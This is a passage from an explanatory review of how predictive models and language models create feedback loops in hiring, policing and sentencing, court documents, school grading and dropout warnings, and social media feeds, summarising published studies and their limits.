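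After the platform launched its writing tool, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance that an employer contacted the worker fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers vanished. The value of tailoring fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so people who tailored their own letters lost some of the reward for doing so. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, and GPT-4 had come out only a month before the launch, so the platform's tool may not have caused the whole decline.

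The workers who used the tool did not clearly benefit. Access to it seemed to raise their chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but this result did not hold under stricter checks. The researchers found no change in total hiring or in wages.

#### An experiment with job-seekers and recruiters

Results from a freelance platform may not apply to graduates looking for a first permanent job. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for real entry-level positions at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. They let a randomly chosen group of the students use ChatGPT. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the study in February 2026.

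Recruiters at the four firms, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants improved the most, but they were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction, but recruiters cared more about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT reduced grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

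In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters and did no better than chance at identifying which ones had involved ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which ones had, the recruiters rated the best human-written letters higher and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. Strong writers who don't use AI could therefore benefit from disclosure. The researchers estimate that weaker signals could make the matching of workers to jobs up to 0.8% less efficient. The students used GPT-3.5, and a current model might do better on the personal sections.

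#### Back to the track record

Employers who stop trusting letters have to rely on other information about applicants. In the data from Cui and colleagues, a worker's reputation score became 22% more important in deciding whom to contact. The evidence on this shift is mixed, however, as UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes a working paper which found that price now matters more in choosing freelancers and experience matters less.

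Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but it may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers on Freelancer.com. Freelancers get reviews only after winning a job, and the site uses those reviews to rank applicants for the next one, so a capable newcomer may stay near the bottom of the list and never get a first review. A good letter used to help newcomers get hired despite this. Cui and colleagues warn that newcomers could lose out, and that the effect could be worse for people seeking a first job, who have no reviews to show.

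## Justice: policing, sentencing and court documents

Police learn little about crime in places they seldom visit. Software that forecasts crime from police records can therefore send officers back to the same streets, where they find more crime and add it to the records. Researchers have proved that this decision loop can keep reinforcing itself in a simplified model, and have reproduced it in simulations. Evidence from working police forces covers only parts of the loop.

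### Drug arrests in Oakland

PredPol, once among the best-known predictive policing products in the US, borrowed its algorithm from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into small squares and calculates the expected rate of crime in each one as

baseline + the sum of θω × e^(−ωt) over past crimes,

where t is the time since each recorded crime, θ is the number of further crimes that each one adds to the forecast, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. The formula contains nothing about residents' race. But it treats all recorded crimes alike, whether a victim called the police or an officer went looking.

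Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the records with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. If the police had followed the algorithm's daily forecasts for 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

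Up to this point, the algorithm had only passed on a bias in its data. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm then calculated a rising probability that most crime was happening in the places it had already targeted.

Oakland's police never used these forecasts, and PredPol said it didn't predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the police. She argues that any crime data will be biased if police or residents record crime more thoroughly in some places than others. Her argument is a good reason to expect inherited bias elsewhere. The strength of the feedback loop is less certain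 because it depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers chose.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has one patrol officer and two districts, A and B. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Each morning she draws a ball, visits the district that colour represents and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

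The fair result in this model is for patrols to match crime, which would give district B 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4% of visits. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, 52.4% of the first new balls will indeed belong to B on average. But those balls send the officer to B more often, so B's share of the next discoveries is higher again. If x is B's current share of visits, its expected share of newly found crimes is

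0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

| B's share of visits | B's share of newly found crimes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The second figure is always higher, so the urn drifts towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher. If the districts have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. The officer can't discover that the rates are the same, because she gets no information about the district she isn't visiting.

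The proof shows where the process ends but not how long it takes. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the average path would need about 7,000 recorded crimes for B's share to reach 60%. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two pairs of Oakland districts, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, all patrols were going to the district with more crime, though it should have received 57% of them in one pair and 61% in the other.

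### Crimes that residents report

Residents also report crimes in places where no officer is on patrol. In the urn model, these reports add balls for both districts every day, wherever the officer goes. The result then depends on how much weight the system gives to crimes that patrols discover. Using the paper's formula with the same crime rates gives these long-run shares:

| Weight on crimes found by patrols | B's long-run share of patrols |
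|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 99% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that residents' reports reduce the error but don't remove it. An equal mix almost eliminates the error for two districts this similar, but the error is larger when crime rates differ more. In the Oakland pair where the fair share was 61%, the same formula gives about 66%.

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that about 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. The runaway loop is therefore a bigger concern for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for burglary. The lower concern about burglary assumes that residents of different districts are equally likely to report a crime.

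### Correcting for where police went

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data without changing the forecasting software. Their method leaves out some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share of them in districts that get more patrols.

Suppose the police send 90% of patrols to district A and 10% to district B, and crime is equally common in both. Out of 100 crimes that patrols find, about 90 will be in A and 10 in B. The correction discards each crime found in A with 90% probability and each crime found in B with 10% probability, which leaves about nine from each district. It keeps every crime that residents report, because those reports don't depend on where the police patrol.

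In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the correction brought the average forecast close to the true crime shares, although individual runs still fluctuated a lot. The correction discards much of the data, and a police force would need accurate records of where its officers had been to use it. The proof assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If they search some residents more aggressively than others, correcting for the number of patrols won't remove the resulting bias.

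### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The experiment randomly assigned each day's map to be drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and officers didn't know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

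In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when it didn't. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose those areas. The researchers attribute this to the higher crime rate there, since arrests per crime were similar or lower.

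| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's areas | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's areas |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

These results count against the claim that this algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than human planning did. They don't show that either method was fair, because the analysts may have been biased too, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Arrest data also leave out stops and searches that don't lead to an arrest. The news outlet The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders carried out this research.

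The trial also didn't test the feedback loop. As Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the trial didn't examine where police would concentrate after long use of the software. Because the two methods alternated in the same divisions, it couldn't show how crime records would have developed under each method alone.

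Patrols may also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. Fewer crimes in a patrolled area would lower its next forecast, so the loop would correct itself. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps at an average level of patrol and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, describe mixed results elsewhere. A trial in Pittsburgh reported a 34% drop in serious violence in temporary hot spots, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, while one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no clear reduction in crime.

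Abandoning predictive software wouldn't necessarily remove the loop either. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both with predictive software and with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over that period, but their bias grew faster. In some runs, the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

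### Victims who don't call the police

PredPol's defenders say it avoids the problem in Oakland by relying on victims' reports. Akpinar and colleagues tested this defence using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime to police, depending on the district. The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then trained an algorithm similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes. The algorithm picked 50 hot spots each day, all one kilometre square.

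In the district of Usaquén, where 18% of residents had been victims of crime but only 13% of victims had reported it, the algorithm predicted about a fifth of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims had reported the crime, it predicted 26% too many hot spots. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the algorithm predicted a hot spot there. A simple moving average of past crimes had much the same problem.

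One way to correct for unreported crime is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but it could still pick the wrong squares within a district because it raises every forecast there by the same factor, while chance leaves more crimes unreported in some squares than in others. Few cities have surveys detailed enough to estimate the reporting rate for each district.

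The experiment shows how victims' reports can produce both over-policing and under-policing, but it doesn't contain a feedback loop because the simulated patrols never changed how much crime occurred or how many people reported it. A loop could form if neglected residents stopped calling the police. It's also hard to predict which communities would be worse off. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which victims were more likely to report assaults when both people involved were Black than in other racial combinations.

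### Systems still in use

Police have dropped or begun phasing out some of the most criticised systems. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The Dutch police began phasing out their national Crime Anticipation System on 1 December 2025, after an internal evaluation, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2026) told parliament that the system used crimes that people had reported to the police.

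Other place-based systems are growing. SoundThinking (2025), a US company, says that the number of customers for its patrol software, ResourceRouter, more than doubled in 2024. Its users include police in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana, and, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*, in Worcester, Massachusetts. In Britain, Amnesty International UK found that at least 33 police forces had used predictive tools, a count that includes past use. Of these, 32 had forecast crime by place and 11 had assessed individuals. Wahl (2025), in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*, summarises research by the campaign group Statewatch on systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain.

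Amnesty argues that British predictive policing tools learn from stop-and-search records that over-represent Black people, who then face more searches. In the year to March 2023, police carried out 24.5 searches per 1,000 Black people and 5.9 per 1,000 white people. These figures show a disparity in records that may be used as training data, but they can't show how much of it earlier forecasts caused.

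US Border Patrol uses prediction on individuals. Its programme monitors millions of drivers and flags those whose travel patterns it considers suspicious, according to *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). Some of its units also analyse people's finances and ask local police to stop them, as 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported in September 2026. If such a programme learned only from the stops it prompted, its data would leave out anything it had missed among other drivers.

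### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Courts and prison services use risk scores to estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another crime. One British system assesses more than 1,300 people a day and influences decisions about imprisonment and parole, according to Statewatch research that Wahl describes in *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects*.

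A risk score could help make its own prediction come true if a judge detains someone because of it and detention makes that person more likely to offend later. The person might lose a job or home while in jail, for example. A conviction also goes on their record and can raise their next score, even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Researchers have studied these steps separately.

**From score to detention.** A high risk score affects detention only if it changes what judges decide. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied Kentucky after the state required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. The requirement had only a small effect on releases, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

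The evidence is strongest for the link from detention to conviction. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned largely by chance to stricter or more lenient bail judges. For defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, release lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer of them pleaded guilty.

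Studies differ on whether pretrial detention increases crime overall. Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect, because detention prevented some crimes before trial but increased crime afterwards. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) examined people accused of minor offences in Harris County, Texas. Detained defendants faced about 30% more new felony charges over the next 18 months than similar defendants who had been released.

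Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would later face a felony charge if released. With a 30% increase, 26 would face one if all were detained, and a score that had predicted 26% would look accurate. None of these studies retrained a score on such outcomes, so they support the individual links in the feedback loop but do not demonstrate the whole loop.

Detention can also hide a score's mistakes, which is another case of selective labels. Ensign and colleagues note that data on reoffending exist only for people who were released.

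Errors can last for years even without a feedback loop. Inspectors found that the Dutch probation service had been using swapped formulas in its risk tool since 2018 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The tool relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and usually underestimated the risk of reoffending. The service has stopped using it for now.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Language models now write some of the records that police and courts rely on. Draft One, which the US company Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. As with medical scribes, a mistake that the officer misses becomes part of the official account, which prosecutors may use and which may be summarised in crime databases.

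Readers of a police report drafted with a language model often can't tell which words came from the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed its report-writing software, Draft One, not to keep the original draft. If a report contained a false statement, a defence lawyer couldn't compare the draft with the final version to find out whether the officer or the software had introduced it.

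Two US states passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with generative AI. Utah requires a notice on these reports. California's Senate Bill 524 requires a similar disclosure and makes agencies keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. It also restricts what vendors can do with the information police give them. The saved drafts could help a developer separate the officer's words from the model's, which a notice alone would not do.

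### Invented court cases

Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents with plausible names and citations. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI.

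Such errors have also appeared in judges' own orders. In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced orders that contained serious errors. They later told a Senate inquiry that members of their staff had used AI to draft the orders. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, an appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

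An invented case in a court order is more dangerous than one in a lawyer's filing, because other lawyers and search tools treat orders as authoritative. A chatbot that looks up the order could repeat the citation without being retrained. Courts also print invented citations in the rulings that punish lawyers for using them. A filter that selects court documents for training data might keep such a citation without the court's explanation that the case is fake.

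### Dialect and hypothetical sentences

A language model can also treat defendants differently because of their dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked the models to judge the writer in a hypothetical trial. The texts had nothing to do with the alleged crime.

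| Hypothetical decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for murder, instead of life in prison | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The researchers never mentioned race in these tests. When they asked about African Americans directly, the newer models gave much more favourable answers, so a check that used only direct questions would have missed the bias. But the experiment gave the models almost no information except dialect, no court was using them to sentence people, and they are now several generations old.

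Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found that models linked dialect speakers with negative traits, though it didn't test sentencing. In its tests, naming the dialect increased the bias more than showing the model a text written in it.

A decision loop would require a court to follow such a model's advice and a developer to train on the sentences the court imposed. The text loop requires fewer steps, because developers already train on court documents. The Pile, a public training collection released in 2020, contained a large archive of US court opinions. But no published study appears to have traced an AI-drafted police report or an invented citation into a later model's training data, or measured its effect on that model.

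## Education: grading, early warnings and student writing

Schools use models to predict which students will drop out, and students and teachers now write with language models. Each use can change the grades, essays and graduation records that later models learn from. No published study appears to have followed a feedback loop in education through retraining, so the evidence covers only individual steps of the loop.

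### Forecasting who will drop out

An early-warning system gives each student a risk score so that schools know whom to help. If a high score leads a school to tutor a student, she may graduate despite the forecast. But the forecast can be self-fulfilling if teachers see the score, expect less of her and give her easier work, so that she falls behind.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined a predictive model that Wisconsin launched in 2012. The model used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate the student's chance of graduating on time. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The model ranked students fairly well, but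 most high-risk students still graduated on time.

The researchers measured the label's effect by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of the high-risk cut-off. These students were nearly identical, so any difference in their graduation rates probably came from the label. Those just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal, done nothing or done slight harm. This gives little support to the fear of lowered expectations, but the comparison doesn't show the label's effect on students far below the cut-off.

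Wisconsin retrained its models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders was trained on data from students who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. At least three of those five cohorts had already received scores from earlier models. Nobody measured how the earlier scores affected the later ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that the state also collected no systematic data on the help schools gave in response to the scores. The models' developers therefore couldn't separate a student's original risk from the effect of a warning.

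If the help worked, retraining the model could have made similar students less likely to get it, as with the sepsis warnings. The system labelled students high-risk when their score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5. If extra attention raised a group's chance of graduating from 75% to 80%, the retrained model would place similar students in the moderate-risk group, where they would have lower priority.

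#### What the school alone reveals

Perdomo and colleagues also trained two new models, one on all the available data and one only on data about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and local income. Among the 11% of students that each model rated most at risk, 61% of those chosen with individual data graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen without it. If an intervention raises every student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group.

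School-level data worked so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. The simpler model would miss struggling students in successful schools. The researchers also caution against applying the result to places with a very different social make-up, such as New York City.

#### Unequal false alarms

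*False Alarm* (2023), Todd Feathers's investigation for The Markup, reported an internal state analysis of how often the Wisconsin system wrongly flagged students. The false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students.

Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system gave white students a score of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore help white students before non-white students with the same risk.

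Both findings can be true if the false-alarm rate is the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged. This invented example has 100 students in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 30 | 5 |
| Flagged students who graduate | 18 (60%) | 4 (80%) |
| Unflagged students who graduate | 65 | 92 |
| Share of all graduates who were flagged | 22% | 4% |

Graduates in group A are five times as likely to have been flagged as those in group B, yet flagged students in group B are less likely to need help than those in group A. The false alarms give group A extra support if a flag brings tutoring, but they do harm if it lowers teachers' expectations. Wisconsin withdrew the scores in October 2023 to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs, according to a letter from the state's education department to districts (Wisconsin DPI, 2023).

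### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its main school exams, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical formula to replace them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the formula ignored the estimated grades and worked out how many of each grade the school should receive:

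share of a grade = school's past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years).

The expected shares come from students' results in earlier exams, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available. Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students got an A in past years. If this year's students did better in their earlier exams, so that the expected share rises from 12% to 14%, and r is 1, then 12% of them get an A. In a class of 25, that makes three As, so the student ranked fourth can't get one, however good she is.

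Ofqual distrusted the teachers' grades because they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual decided not to reward schools that had been improving, because few improved consistently. In an analysis of exams for 16-year-olds, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average change two years in a row.

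In tests on 2019 data, the formula predicted grades to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a student can lose a university place by one grade. Teachers had not ranked earlier classes, so the tests used rankings based on students' actual exam results, which left out any mistakes teachers might make in ranking.

If England had kept the formula, the 2020 grades would have become part of each school's past results. A school that started teaching better could not have shown it without exam results to compare with the forecast. This would have been an extreme case of a self-fulfilling prediction, because the forecast itself would have been recorded as the outcome.

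The cycle stopped before a second round. Nearly 36% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and students protested. Four days after publishing the results, Ofqual decided to give students their teachers' grades unless the formula's were higher, a change recorded in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021). By then, about 15,000 students had lost their first-choice university place because of the calculated grades.

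Past results still somewhat influenced the final grades. Ofqual found that schools had often checked teachers' estimates against those results, partly because they knew the formula would do the same. For 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms", according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021).

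### Language models as graders

Grades can also become training data, because developers train automated graders on essays that have already been marked. If a language model marked those essays, the new grader could learn the model's mistakes.

*Can AI provide useful holistic essay scoring?* (Tate, Steiss and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's grades with those of trained people on three collections of secondary-school essays. The grades were within one point of each other on a six-point scale for 76% to 89% of essays. Agreement within a point is a weak test, because most essays get a middling grade and a careless grader would often come that close. The researchers thought ChatGPT might be good enough for low-stakes feedback.

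Average agreement can also hide differences between groups. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024), of the testing organisation ETS, had GPT-4o grade more than 13,000 essays. Its scores averaged about 0.9 points below human scores overall, but about 1.1 points below for Asian American writers. Adding 0.9 points to every grade would correct the overall gap but still leave Asian American students about 0.2 points below their human scores on average. The researchers didn't establish the cause, and newer models may behave differently.

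Human graders sometimes prefer machine-written work. In *A real-world test of Artificial Intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted GPT-4 answers to online psychology exams at the University of Reading. Markers failed to notice 94% of the submissions, and on average they graded the GPT-4 answers about half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. A grading model trained on such marks could learn to reward chatbot prose. A language model might also favour such prose through self-preference, but the experiments that measured this tendency were about hiring and can't establish how large it would be for student essays.

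A developer can prevent this loop by training only on human grades. Texas took this approach when it introduced automated scoring for written answers in its state tests. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the system learned from about 3,000 answers that people had graded and does not learn from the answers it scores.

### Dividing a class into teams

Language models may also influence which skills students get to practise. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to divide invented classes of 28 students into four software teams. The students' names suggested their gender and nationality. When the models saw only names, all three were much more likely to put women in interface design and men in core development, the main programming work.

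Adding skills reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Each student now had skills that suited two teams, and the models assigned students to one of those teams in 99.2% of cases. When the two teams were core development and interface design, a man's odds of being assigned to core development were 1.43 times a woman's with DeepSeek, 2.53 times with GPT-4.1 and 2.81 times with GPT-5.2. If a woman had a 50% chance, an equally qualified man would have about a 59%, 72% or 74% chance, respectively.

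An instructor would struggle to spot this, because each assignment looks reasonable on its own. If the women then gained less programming experience, their CVs would show it, and a hiring model trained on those CVs could treat it as a difference in ability. The researchers tested only the assignments, and the rest of this decision loop is an inference. They recommend leaving out unnecessary clues such as names, which should be easy when teams are based on skills.

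### Detectors and second-language writers

Many teachers use AI-text detectors to look for cheating. Early detectors often treated predictable text (low perplexity) as a sign of machine writing. People writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences, so these detectors can mistake their writing for a machine's.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written 61% of 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They wrongly flagged few essays by US eighth-graders.

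This bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), also at ETS, built detectors using essays from the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, they report near-perfect accuracy and no sign of bias against non-native speakers. But they trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of essay, so the result may not apply to ordinary coursework. Commercial detectors have also improved since 2023, but the small Pangram test described earlier did not focus on second-language students. Even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 honest essays.

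Detectors could also push students towards the tools they are meant to discourage. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. A student who feared a false accusation would have been safer letting a chatbot polish her work. Students have described recording their drafts, avoiding words associated with AI and using "humanizer" software to disguise chatbot text, but these accounts don't show how common such habits are. Avoiding those words could weaken a user loop, while disguising chatbot text could make it harder for developers to filter out of later training data.

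### What students learn

In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54% of US middle and high school students said they used AI for school, according to Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. Homework that a chatbot wrote is a poor measure of what a student has learned, so the most useful studies test students without AI.

In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently.

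| Students | Use of AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in Brazil | Preparing a presentation | Worse on a surprise test |
| 22 programmers at a US university | Writing code with an assistant | No improvement about a week later |
| 211 US undergraduates | Studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay | Better knowledge, even a week later |
| 58 US high school students | Reading an interactive textbook with quizzes | Better, even 3 to 7 days later |

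In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), high school students in Turkey practised maths with GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the harm. However, in a newer study that Walker and colleagues describe, US college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints.

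Another study in the review examined a maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on those problems, relative to the graph problems, in supervised tests. If the platform adapts its lessons to students' practice answers, it may count material as mastered when a chatbot solved the problems. The study didn't test whether the platform's own predictions got worse.

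Teachers' use of AI can also affect students. Teaching assistants at a US university who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback. Their students revised their work more successfully but did no better on a later test. In Turkey, giving secondary teachers a general AI tool reduced students' motivation. It had no clear effect on test scores overall, but scores fell among students of weaker teachers.

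Most of the newer studies involve university students, and many are preprints. Some follow students for a week or more, but none shows whether gains or losses last for years.

### Whether weaker learning would reduce human text

Some people fear that students who let chatbots do their work will grow into adults who write less, or can't write well without help. Future models would then have less independent human text to learn from. Under Taori and Hashimoto's limit, halving the human share of new labels doubles the maximum bias a feedback loop can add.

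This is a conjecture with several untested steps. The experiments show that some uses of AI reduce what students know soon afterwards, but they do not show that those students later publish less or write less original work. The effect would also be slow, because today's schoolchildren will be writing for decades. Their essays rarely reach the open web, although an essay pasted into a chatbot can become training data if the company trains on users' chats.

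AI could instead increase the supply of useful human writing if it helps more people learn to express what they know. In the study of 211 undergraduates, those who had used AI wrote clearer and more relevant essays when they later worked without it, though their essays were not better overall.

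## Social media: feeds, moderation and machine-written posts

Social media platforms use predictive models to rank posts and detect abusive ones. Language models learn from some of these posts and now also write posts. Experiments on real platforms have tested how feeds affect users, but the evidence on what later models learn comes mostly from simulations and laboratory studies.

### How a feed trains itself

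To build a feed, a platform uses a model to predict how likely a user is to like, share or answer each available post. It puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top, where she is most likely to see them, and then retrains the model on her reactions. If a post never appears in her feed, the model gets no direct evidence that she would have liked it.

Even for the posts she does see, a click partly reflects their position. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users who choose whichever item has the highest value of

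appeal × rank^(−0.8).

Under this rule, an item in tenth place must be about 6.3 times as appealing as the one in first place before a user picks it instead. A model that treats every click as a sign of preference will therefore overrate whatever it previously put at the top. The researchers call this algorithmic confounding.

The researchers tested four common types of recommender on 100 simulated users, including one that ranked items by popularity and one that relied on people's social networks. They compared these with an ideal recommender that knew every user's true preferences. When they trained each recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it in every round, the choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the gap kept growing. Users got no extra benefit from this, and those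 who were worst off generally made choices closest to their nearest neighbour's.

The users' tastes never changed in this simulation, so a feed can reduce the variety of what people choose without changing what they like. Better predictions wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger supply of items slowed the narrowing.

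Confounded data can also mislead the people who test recommenders. Researchers often use ratings from MovieLens, a website that recommends films that similar users liked. Chaney and colleagues point out that a new recommender that works the same way will probably score well on these data, because the users who gave the ratings had been following that kind of advice.

### Replies from people who disagree

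People's reactions to posts can also be a poor guide to what they want to see. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on a study by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein, who led research on 715 US users of X. Participants answered a survey about their values, and a browser extension recorded posts from the accounts they followed and from the algorithm's "For You" feed. People generally followed accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values.

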